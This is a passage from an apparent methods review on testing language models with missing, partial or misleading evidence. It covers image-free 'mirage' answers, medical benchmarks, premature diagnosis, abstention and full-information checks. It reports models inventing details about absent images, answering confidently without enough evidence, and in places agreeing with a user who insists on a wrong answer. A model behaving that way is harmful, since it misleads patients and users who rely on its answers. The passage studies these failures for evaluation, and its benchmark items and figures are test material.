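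The remaining failures were harder to see. For example, where the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, a model might reply that the required score is 6.5. Under the stricter instruction, Haiku judged that 2% of its own answers to covered parts added claims of this sort, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged that 17% of the same answers did. Haiku's lead over Llama without the instruction also disappeared when Sonnet was the judge. An evaluator who compares models this way should therefore use more than one judge and check a sample by hand.

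Some standard metrics don't suit this test. RAGAS faithfulness measures the share of a response's statements that the context supports, and it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It flagged all 20 responses that Mohammadi checked, including five he had judged clean.

### Questions about images that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues put together 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models with no image. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues call a reply that did neither a *mirage*. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates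 rose to between 90 and 100%.

Some invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. They told the model that one image was attached when none was, as the software around a model might do if an upload failed. Gemini diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings. Models produced fewer mirages in their companies' own chat apps than through direct access, but the rates became similar when an attachment was mentioned in the prompt. Evaluators should therefore test a model through the interface its users will have, and include failed uploads.

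### How much accuracy survives

An evaluator can also measure how much of its accuracy a model keeps when the evidence is removed. Asadi and colleagues divide accuracy without the images by accuracy with them. The average was the 70 to 80% mentioned earlier, and individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

This ratio overstates what a model can work out from the text, because guessing gets some answers right. Suppose a model is right on 60% of four-option questions with the image and 40% without it. The ratio is 40/60, or 67%. But random guessing would get 25% right in both cases, so the evaluator should subtract it from both figures:

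(accuracy without − chance) / (accuracy with − chance) = (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.43.

The model keeps only 43% of its accuracy above chance. Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to apply the same correction to three benchmarks. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, and Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four.

| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Simple ratio | Above chance |
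|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

By these figures, Gemini 3 Pro relies on images much more than GPT-5.1 does. The figures also conflict with the same paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

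The prompts for these three benchmarks required the models to choose exactly one option, so the results show how much the text alone reveals about the answers, but not whether the models would have abstained if allowed. Some of the clues in the text are legitimate, such as a written case history, but others come from how people wrote the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading model they tested, and the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

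GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model assumes an image is present, it picks up on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one model, and the added instruction also asked the model to give a reason. Evaluators looking for questions that a model can answer without the image shouldn't tell it that the image is missing, because they would overlook some of those questions.

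Removing all such questions creates a different problem, because scores on the remaining questions understate how well a model interprets images. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter had kept only questions that the model got wrong from the text alone, so whenever it gave the same answer with the image, it was wrong again. The filtered scores can still help to compare the three models, as Asadi and colleagues intended.

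### Why models answer without the image

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from clues in the text without using any visual information, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. To look for signs of mirages when the image was present, the researchers labelled a reply mirage-like if the model had given the same answer in similar words without the image. They then trained classifiers to predict this label from the model's activations.

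With pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image, a simple classifier identified mirage-like replies in a set of radiology questions 72 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The labels are only a proxy, because a model that reads an image correctly may also have been able to guess the answer without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave a causal test of the two explanations to future work. If they are right, rewriting questions to remove clues would prevent only the first kind of mirage.

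Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to training. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a training loss only slightly higher than the best model that uses it:

loss ignoring the image − loss using the image = I(A; V | Q),

where I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. When most questions give away their answers, this difference is small and training gives the model little reason to look. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to one.

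They therefore trained ten open models on questions paired with correct, blank and wrong images, teaching them to refuse when the image was blank or wrong. Before training, the models produced mirages in 45 to 88% of held-out cases with a blank or wrong image. After training, they did so in 3 to 18%. Mirages disappeared for blank images, and most of the remaining ones involved a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray. Training the models on refusals in general did not have this effect. However, the training also led to refusals of questions with the correct image. One model, trained four times with different random seeds, declined between 3.5 and 25% of them. Developers who train a model this way need to check each trained version for unnecessary refusals.

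### Removing the correct option from medical questions

Handler and colleagues mixed 250 MedQA questions that lacked their correct option with 250 intact ones as controls. They ran every question with a normal prompt and with a safety prompt, which required the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

They also used 861 open-ended health questions and 191 adversarial ones that physicians wrote to draw out unsafe advice. For these, the safety prompt asked the models to express uncertainty when information was lacking and to recommend immediate care when a situation might be urgent. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model committed too early, first with the normal prompt and then with the safety prompt.

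| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | Open health questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

The safety prompt reduced premature answers from every model on every test, though most models still answered too early in a large share of MedQA and adversarial cases. With the prompt, four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on intact multiple-choice questions. Grok 3 improved most on MedQA but lost more accuracy, so some of its improvement came from general caution. On open questions with enough context, the models asked for clarification or referred the user elsewhere in only 3.5% of cases under either prompt.

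If an open question lacked context but showed no sign of danger, any direct answer that didn't ask for clarification counted as premature. That could include even a careful answer covering several possible causes. GPT-5.4 supplied the main labels and was also one of the models tested, although Claude Opus 4.7, as a second judge, agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement).

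Some of the adversarial questions include adequate evidence. In one, the user describes a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asks for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Those signs are ample evidence that the plan is unsafe, so a model that writes the notes has failed to challenge the user.

A similar objection applies to the MedQA results. Removing the correct option leaves the clinical evidence in place, as it did in the toucan question, so the test measures whether a model rejects a list of wrong answers. If failing this test reflected a general readiness to answer without enough information, the models should rank similarly on MedQA and on the open questions, but the rank correlation is only 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the correct option removed and second worst on the open questions. Five models are too few to be sure, but the objection looks sound.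 The broader finding that models commit too early doesn't depend on MedQA, because they also did so on open questions that did lack context.

The wording of the abstention option matters too. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%, although GPT-5 was more accurate on the original questions. The paper treats any other choice as a failure to recognise missing evidence. But the questions still contained all their clinical information, so the new option was usually false as well, and a model that had worked out the right answer had no true option to choose.

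GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69 after the replacement. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The test would have been fairer with an option such as "None of the above."

In another experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, but left the questions unchanged. GPT-4o's confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 under the strongest warning, which they count as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But its accuracy was 78% without the warning and 80% with it, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. An evaluator has to change the evidence itself to test whether confidence follows it.

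### Missing and conflicting findings

For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short cases in which a model had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. The cases varied in how strongly they favoured one diagnosis and in whether their findings were clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal gave each case to GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, in three prompt formats.

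The model's average confidence was 81% for clear cases, 77% for conflicting ones and 71% for incomplete ones. After Nazzal adjusted for how strongly the findings as a whole favoured one diagnosis, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points and conflict by only 0.1.

Conflicting findings should not necessarily lower confidence any further. If Nazzal's weights measured the strength of each finding perfectly, two cases with the same overall balance would deserve the same confidence, even if one contained findings on both sides. The model's accuracy is better evidence of a fault. When conflicting findings moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline, the model was right in four trials out of nine but had an average confidence of 73%. When findings were missing from cases of the same strength, it was right in seven out of nine, with 69% confidence. Each figure comes from only three cases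 in three formats, so this possible weakness needs more testing.

Nazzal also tested GPT-5.5, which correctly answered all 108 trials that had a definite answer, with an average confidence of 79%. Its confidence still varied with the evidence, but because it made no errors, these trials can't show whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Testing newer models requires harder cases, especially ones close to the boundary between the two diagnoses.

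### Reasoning models and missing premises

In the largest comparison of this kind, models that reason before answering were less likely to abstain, even though reasoning gives them more opportunity to notice that something is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For three maths and science benchmarks, they made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. For example, "A baker makes 12 trays of nine rolls and sells 70. How many rolls are left?" would become "How many rolls are left?"

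The models almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical cases with patient details withheld. Llama models of different sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, abstained about equally often.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, pairing DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on the maths and science questions that reasoning training is meant to help with. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

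The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and the model sometimes invented the missing facts. This fits the evidence in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. They examined Tülu 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, and found that the model became worse at abstaining after the stage that used this kind of training.

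Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, so the finding may not hold for newer models. A system prompt that described when to abstain also made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without causing many more unnecessary refusals. An evaluator can check a newer model by removing the deciding evidence from the same cases and running them with reasoning on and off. They should score the final answer separately from the reasoning, because a user may see only the answer.

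## Supplying the missing evidence and asking again

A full-information check reverses the removal test. The evaluator starts with an incomplete case and supplies what is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, the psychologists Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) ran a version of this on people. They gave 1,261 people in the United States an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, and asked whether the school should merge with another or stay separate. The full article made three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. A control group of 252 people read all seven. Everyone else read the neutral point and the arguments for one side only, unaware that anything was missing.

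The people who read about half the information rated it as adequate as the control group rated theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. They felt equally able to make a good decision and were slightly more confident in their decision (71% compared with 65%). What they decided depended heavily on which half they had read. About 88% of those who saw the case for merging recommended it, compared with 23% of those who saw the case against it and 55% of the control group.

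Half of the people with one-sided articles then read the missing arguments and decided again. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that people would hold to their first impressions. About two thirds of them kept their recommendation, but enough switched that 52% of the group now favoured merging, close to the control group's 55%. The group's average confidence fell from 71% to 67%.

People who have read only one side understandably feel more confident, since they have seen fewer reasons for doubt. Their mistake was to assume that the article was complete. They probably found it easy to change their minds about a fictional school, and Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that people with strong prior opinions, such as those about capital punishment, would be harder to persuade.

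The researchers did not ask participants who would read the second article whether the first had been adequate, because the question might have made them feel tricked. Evaluators of language models can avoid this problem by asking it in a separate copy of the conversation.

### The procedure and a worked example

1. Give the model the question and the partial evidence. Record its answer, and read its confidence in a separate call.
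2. Open a fresh copy of the conversation that contains the question and all the evidence, but not the first answer. Record the answer and confidence again.
3. Compare the two results case by case.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers on partial evidence, each with 90% confidence, and the evaluator then supplies the rest.

| | Right with full evidence | Wrong with full evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
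| **Right with partial evidence** | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| **Wrong with partial evidence** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the five answers that stay wrong are the same wrong answers as before, then

survival rate = (70 + 5) / 100 = 75%,

accuracy before = 75%, accuracy after = 90%,

overconfidence before = 90 − 75 = 15 percentage points.

With only 100 answers, the true overconfidence could be from about 7 to 23 points. If the model's confidence is still 90% with the full evidence, it is now perfectly calibrated, but only because its accuracy has risen to 90%. An evaluator who tested it only on complete files would have missed the overconfidence.

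The survival rate and the first accuracy are both 75% by coincidence. A model that never changed an answer would have a survival rate of 100% and an accuracy of 75% both times, so a high survival rate does not show that the first answers were good. The evaluator should report all four counts. Here the added evidence led the model to correct 20 of its 25 wrong answers (80%) and to replace 5 of its 75 right answers with wrong ones (7%).

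Some answers would have changed without the new evidence, because sampled answers vary. Asking again with the same partial evidence shows roughly how many. If 25 answers in 100 change when the missing evidence is added, and 8 in 100 change when the question is repeated without it, the new evidence accounts for roughly 17 of the 25 changes.

### Diagnosis with a marked point of sufficiency

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,050 cases built from published medical case reports. The model receives about 26 findings per case, such as a symptom or a scan result, one at a time. After each finding it must either wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and choosing ends the case. The prompt tells it to wait until the evidence rules out the other nine. The researchers marked the first turn in each case at which the evidence does so, on average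 the 21st.

The study tested nine models without extended reasoning and also tested seven of them with it. An early answer is one given before the marked turn. Accuracy covers only the cases in which the model gave a diagnosis.

| Model | Early answers, reasoning off → on | Accuracy, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% → 99.7% | 10.9% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% → 99.7% | 30.5% → 12.0% |
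| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 99.6% | 59.2% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% → 99.6% | 55.4% → 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% → 94.9% | 70.2% → 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% → 94.1% | 72.9% → 36.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6% → 97.3% | 70.5% → 28.5% |

With reasoning on, almost every answer came too early. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models abstain less, but the effect here is far larger. Even when answers up to two turns early count as on time, 86 to 98% were still too early. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which the researchers ran only without reasoning, answered early in 16 and 17% of cases. These two models and DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed to answer at all in about a third of cases.

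The pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. In a separate baseline run on the same benchmark, Kimi K2.6 answered early in 49.6% of cases rather than 17.0%.

To measure a model's belief in each diagnosis at each turn, Feng and colleagues copied the conversation, added the start of a reply that stopped just before the diagnosis letter, and read the probability of each of the ten letters. They then divided each probability by the total for all ten. If "C" had a probability of 0.24 and the total was 0.60, the model's belief in diagnosis C was 0.40. Because they used a copy, the probe didn't affect the original conversation.

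At the marked turn, the models' average belief in the correct diagnosis was between 0.70 and 0.86, but these averages cover only the cases that were still open. Qwen3-8B had already closed all but nine of its cases, and with reasoning on, no model had more than 51 left. The cases a model leaves open may well differ from those it closes early.

### What happened to the early answers

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem with a full-information check. For each early answer, they built a new context with all the evidence up to the marked turn but without the model's earlier diagnosis. Where the early answer had been wrong, the correct diagnosis now had the highest probability in 49.2 to 78.4% of cases, depending on the model, so these errors came from stopping too soon. In the remaining cases, the model still favoured a wrong diagnosis despite having enough evidence to exclude it.

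A few of the wrong answers would have been corrected on any second try. Comparing neighbouring turns is less open to this objection, because it uses a fresh context each time and includes the early answers that were right. Adding only the finding that completed the evidence raised belief in the correct diagnosis by 0.25 to 0.33 on average.

The probes show which diagnosis a model favours, but the model might not submit it. The researchers therefore reran every case that had ended early and blocked any diagnosis before the marked turn. They deleted each blocked answer from the conversation so the model couldn't see that it had already answered. From the marked turn on, the model could answer or keep waiting. The last two columns of the table show shares of all the early cases.

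| Model | Early cases | Accuracy before → after delay | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% → 55.6% | 47.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19.4% → 67.8% | 50.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 32.6% → 62.3% | 32.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 522 | 32.6% → 76.2% | 45.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 431 | 43.2% → 81.4% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% → 82.8% | 38.8% | 3.1% |
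| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 258 | 37.2% → 69.4% | 38.4% | 6.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% → 79.5% | 39.2% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 178 | 45.5% → 77.0% | 37.1% | 5.6% |

For every model, at least six answers changed from wrong to right for each one that changed from right to wrong. Over the whole benchmark, the gain ranged from 5 points for the Kimi models, which rarely answered early, to 45 points for Qwen3-8B.

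The delay test doesn't show that the marked turn itself matters. A model has more evidence at any later turn, so part of the gain might appear even if the block ended sooner. A second version of the test that lifts the block a few turns before the marked one would measure this. The test also relies on labels that nobody has in a real clinic, so Feng and colleagues then built a control system that checks the evidence before allowing a diagnosis.

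Confidence alone predicted which submitted diagnoses were wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen3-14B and 0.77 for Qwen3.8-27B. Adding the model's tendency to submit and how much its beliefs had just changed raised these to 0.82 and 0.79. Prediction improved for seven of the nine models.

### The order of findings and misleading findings

When the researchers shuffled the findings that came before the marked turn, the final outcome changed in 29 to 53% of cases. Much of this is unsurprising, because the order determines which findings a model has seen if it answers early. A more informative comparison uses only pairs of runs that both reached the marked turn, where the model had seen the same findings. Its beliefs at that point were nearly identical, but the outcomes still differed in 4 to 21% of cases.

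Even that may not be an effect of order, because reassigning the letters A to J among the ten diagnoses, with no other change, altered the outcome in 10 to 29% of cases. Some of the apparent sensitivity to order is probably general instability. Repeating the runs in the original order would show how much of it is.

For 318 cases, Feng and colleagues wrote a weak and a strong version of an extra finding that favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. One patient was a 56-year-old man losing his hearing in one ear because of a fungus ball. In his case, the strong version added a pressure test that suggested trapped fluid instead. A later tissue sample showed fungal threads, which confirmed the fungus ball.

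The strong finding, when placed early, raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 points more than the weak one did, and lowered final accuracy by 1 to 27 points. Part of the shift in belief is reasonable, since a strong clue should count until something overrules it. The effect of misleading findings that arrived after the evidence was sufficient is harder to excuse. The correct diagnosis ranked first at the end 4 to 18 points less often when these findings were strong than when they were weak.

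### Limits of the benchmark

Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) marked the turn at which the evidence becomes sufficient, and Feng and colleagues kept a case only if all three chose the same turn. This and other checks left 1,810 of 7,472 candidate questions. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 of them and judged 94% accurate, although their own choices of turn varied, with a standard deviation of 0.84 turns.

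Requiring unanimity makes the labels more reliable but favours cases with one obvious deciding finding, which many patients don't have. Another filter removed questions that strong models could answer from superficial cues. This makes the benchmark harder, but it also discards cases in which an early answer would have been right, so early answers look worse here than they would in ordinary practice.

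The benchmark also limits the candidates to ten fixed diseases, and ruling out nine of them takes less evidence than ruling out every disease a doctor might consider. A finding that is sufficient in the benchmark could therefore leave several possibilities open in a hospital.

### Psychiatry and blood cancer

*Ask Before You Diagnose*, the psychiatric benchmark, has 1,048 notes from a hospital in Romania, each divided into three to five sections that the model receives one at a time. To create the labels, two psychiatrists marked the first section at which a diagnosis was justified. When both thought the note was sufficient for a diagnosis, they chose the same section 94.1% of the time.

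Unless the prompt mentioned abstaining, the models made the great majority of their diagnoses before that section. When the evidence was still insufficient at the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. So when the prompt allowed Gemini to abstain, it held back mainly because of the instructions.

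Premature diagnoses were less accurate than timely ones. This is weaker evidence than the delay test, because it compares different patients, and the ones diagnosed prematurely may have been harder to diagnose. But the models were also less accurate on the same notes when they received them in sections than when they had the complete note from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate with complete notes, had the largest drop. The two psychiatrists gave the same full diagnostic code in only 79.9% of the cases they both considered sufficient, which limits how accurate a model can be on this measure.

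In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases in which the models had to ask for the evidence themselves. Each case had three rounds, running from the first appointment to long-term treatment. In each round, the model could request test results one at a time before giving a diagnosis. The counts below cover 630 model-case pairs.

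| | Correct in round 3 | Wrong or partly correct in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct in round 1** | 151 | 156 |
| **Wrong or partly correct in round 1** | 111 | 212 |

The models recovered from 34.4% of their early errors and lost 50.8% of their correct diagnoses. Unlike in the worked example, these figures don't show that more evidence made the models worse, because the later rounds demand more specific answers. In one case, models correctly recognised a bone-marrow disorder in the first round and correctly updated it to acute myeloid leukaemia by the third, but received only partial credit because they left out the genetic subtype and risk group. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. A full-information check must use the same question and marking standard both times.

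The models also lacked full information. They obtained 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last, when some requested only one or two items. An error may therefore have persisted because the model never requested the result that would have exposed it. Models differed widely in how often they corrected their early errors, although the counts are small. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

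### Repeating an earlier answer

In everyday use, the first answer is still in the conversation when the missing evidence arrives. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured how much difference this makes. They took difficult research questions that a model had answered wrongly without any evidence, and put its wrong answer back into a new conversation as something it had already said. They then supplied one of four kinds of evidence:

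- none
- neutral passages on the topic that contain neither the right answer nor the model's wrong one
- partial evidence, from relevant documents that lack the answer
- complete evidence, which includes a passage with the answer

The study covers four open models and 709 questions. The table shows how often a definite answer repeated the earlier error when the conversation contained the flat statement "The answer is [earlier error]".

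| Model | None | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.5% | 65.9% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.6% | 82.6% | 43.7% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.9% | 76.9% | 41.0% | 3.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 97.3% | 90.1% | 75.8% | 27.6% |

Complete evidence nearly eliminated the error in three models, but Nemotron still repeated it in more than a quarter of its answers. These figures exclude abstentions. The other three models often abstained when the evidence was neutral or partial, while Nemotron almost never did.

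An earlier answer can also keep a model from abstaining. Gemma abstained on 383 questions with neutral passages and no earlier answer. When the conversation included the same passages and Gemma's own confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer on 160 of those questions.

### Controls for stubbornness, deference and luck

Either result of a full-information check can mislead. The model may change its answer just because it received another message, whatever the message contains. If it keeps its answer, it may have ignored the evidence, or its first answer may have been a lucky guess.

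Supplying the same evidence with and without the earlier answer controls for stubbornness. Pagadala and colleagues did this with the complete passages. Including the confident earlier answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points, from 73.2% to 57.2%, and lowered the other three models' accuracy by two points or less. Nemotron could therefore answer many of these questions correctly from the passages, but failed because of its earlier answer.

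In another test, a user insisted that the wrong answer was right and asked the model to confirm it. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and gpt-oss's by 12.6. Among the questions gpt-oss had answered correctly without this pressure, it abstained on 34 but agreed with the user on only 19. Since the insistent message changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

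To control for deference, the evaluator sends a follow-up that contains nothing decisive. The neutral passages serve this purpose, and in Qwen3.5 they were enough to displace the earlier answer in about a third of its definite replies. A complete set of controls for one question needs four conversations:

| Conversation | Earlier answer included | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | No | Nothing |
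| Fresh | No | The missing evidence |
| Continued | Yes | The missing evidence |
| Neutral | Yes | A message of similar length that settles nothing |

Suppose 25 of 100 answers change in the continued conversation and 20 change in the neutral one. Most of the changes may be deference, even if the new answers are right. If the model is right 90 times in the fresh conversation and 74 times in the continued one, its earlier answers are making it less accurate.

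A model will keep a correct answer when given the missing evidence, whether the answer was well founded or a lucky guess, so ruling out luck requires a different control. The evaluator can pair the case with another in which the missing evidence supports a different answer. For example, a model might diagnose Hirschsprung disease from the newborn's history and repeat the diagnosis after the biopsy confirms it. That counts in the model's favour only if it drops the diagnosis for a similar baby whose biopsy shows normal nerve cells.

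### Making sure the evidence arrives

The missing evidence must reach the model. Pagadala and colleagues also let two of the models search for themselves and placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the models opened a source that settled the question in only 36 to 46% of these runs. Compared with adding a neutral passage, putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs, which it would be a mistake to count as refusals to change an answer.

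Models can also make worse use of evidence that arrives in pieces. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, split pictures into layers, one for the background and one for each object, which together reproduce the whole picture. Qwen3.5-9B answered 65.6% of questions correctly with the whole picture, 44.3% with all the layers at once and 39.8% with one layer per turn. When the sequence ended with the reassembled picture, it answered 75.1% correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell much less, from 69.3% with the whole picture to 62.1% with one layer per turn. A model that doesn't correct itself when evidence arrives late may therefore be having trouble combining the pieces, so the fresh conversation should present the evidence as one complete file.

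Scoring errors can also create a false effect. In a side experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, a small model answered all 400 questions correctly both with and without an earlier wrong answer present, but the scoring program marked 154 correct without the wrong answer and none correct with it. The program rejected every answer that ended with a source label, and the model added that label more often when the wrong answer was present.

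### Predictable changes in belief

The martingale property also lets an evaluator check for overconfidence without an answer key, because an ideal reasoner's average belief in a fixed answer doesn't change. In the worked example, the model started with 90% confidence in each of 100 answers. Suppose that, with the full evidence, its belief in the original answer rises to 95% in the 75 cases where it keeps the answer and drops to 10% in the 25 where it changes it:

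average later belief in the original answer = 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.74.

An ideal reasoner would still average 0.90, so the model was overconfident by about 16 points, measured against its own later estimates. The test is fair only if the evaluator chooses which evidence to withhold without considering whether that evidence contradicts the first answer.

Published tests of the property have mostly looked at how belief changes when the model receives no new information. He et al. used a slope to measure how far reasoning reinforces a model's starting opinion. They found that telling the model to think critically barely helped, reducing the average slope from 0.075 to 0.072. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides was more promising for forecasts, where the slope was not clearly different from zero in any of the 18 set-ups. But for contested opinions and decisions about papers,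 the slope was still positive in nearly all set-ups.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and recorded its probabilities before each answer. The average probabilities drifted over the first five or so answers and then settled, although the model's only new information was its own answers. An ideal Bayesian reasoner's average would not drift in this way. Earlier work had found violations of this condition on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners in general. Kim and colleagues think the violation is mostly temporary on ordinary questions, though a stable average is only a minimum requirement for Bayesian reasoning. The drift gives evaluators another reason to ask again in a fresh conversation.

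The probes of Feng and colleagues would suit a test with outside evidence because they record a model's belief in all ten diagnoses as each finding arrives. The benchmark is less suitable because it leaves out the cases that models could solve from superficial cues. In the remaining cases, even an ideal reasoner's early favourites would be wrong more often, so its belief in them would fall on average.

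## Adding evidence that is irrelevant, invented or false

If an evaluator adds the hospital's visiting hours to a newborn's medical file, a model's confidence in its diagnosis should stay the same. If its confidence rises, or it becomes more willing to answer, it is responding to the amount of material or its appearance. The evaluator should also test an informative addition of similar length, because a model whose confidence never changes would pass the first test even if it ignored the file.

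### Real hints and placebo hints

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on their twenty-questions and city-guessing games. They fixed the conversations in advance so that every model saw the same clues. At each turn, they measured confidence before the next clue, after the real clue (for example, that the city is inland), and after a placebo given instead of the real clue. The placebo was an exchange like "Is this a valid hint?" with the answer "Yes", which adds a turn but rules out no cities.

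The table gives the average change in confidence over the four models, in percentage points.

| Signal | Twenty questions: placebo | Twenty questions: real clue | City game: placebo | City game: real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | −10.7 | +3.6 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| Agreement among samples | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +9.8 |
| Stated confidence, immediate | −1.9 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
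| Stated confidence, after reasoning | −0.7 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +5.7 |

P(Sufficient) separated real clues from placebos by the widest margin in both games. P(True) was less reliable in the city game, where a placebo raised it by 12 points in Llama 3.1 8B and a real clue raised it by only 10. Stated confidence barely changed with placebos, but it didn't change much with real clues either.

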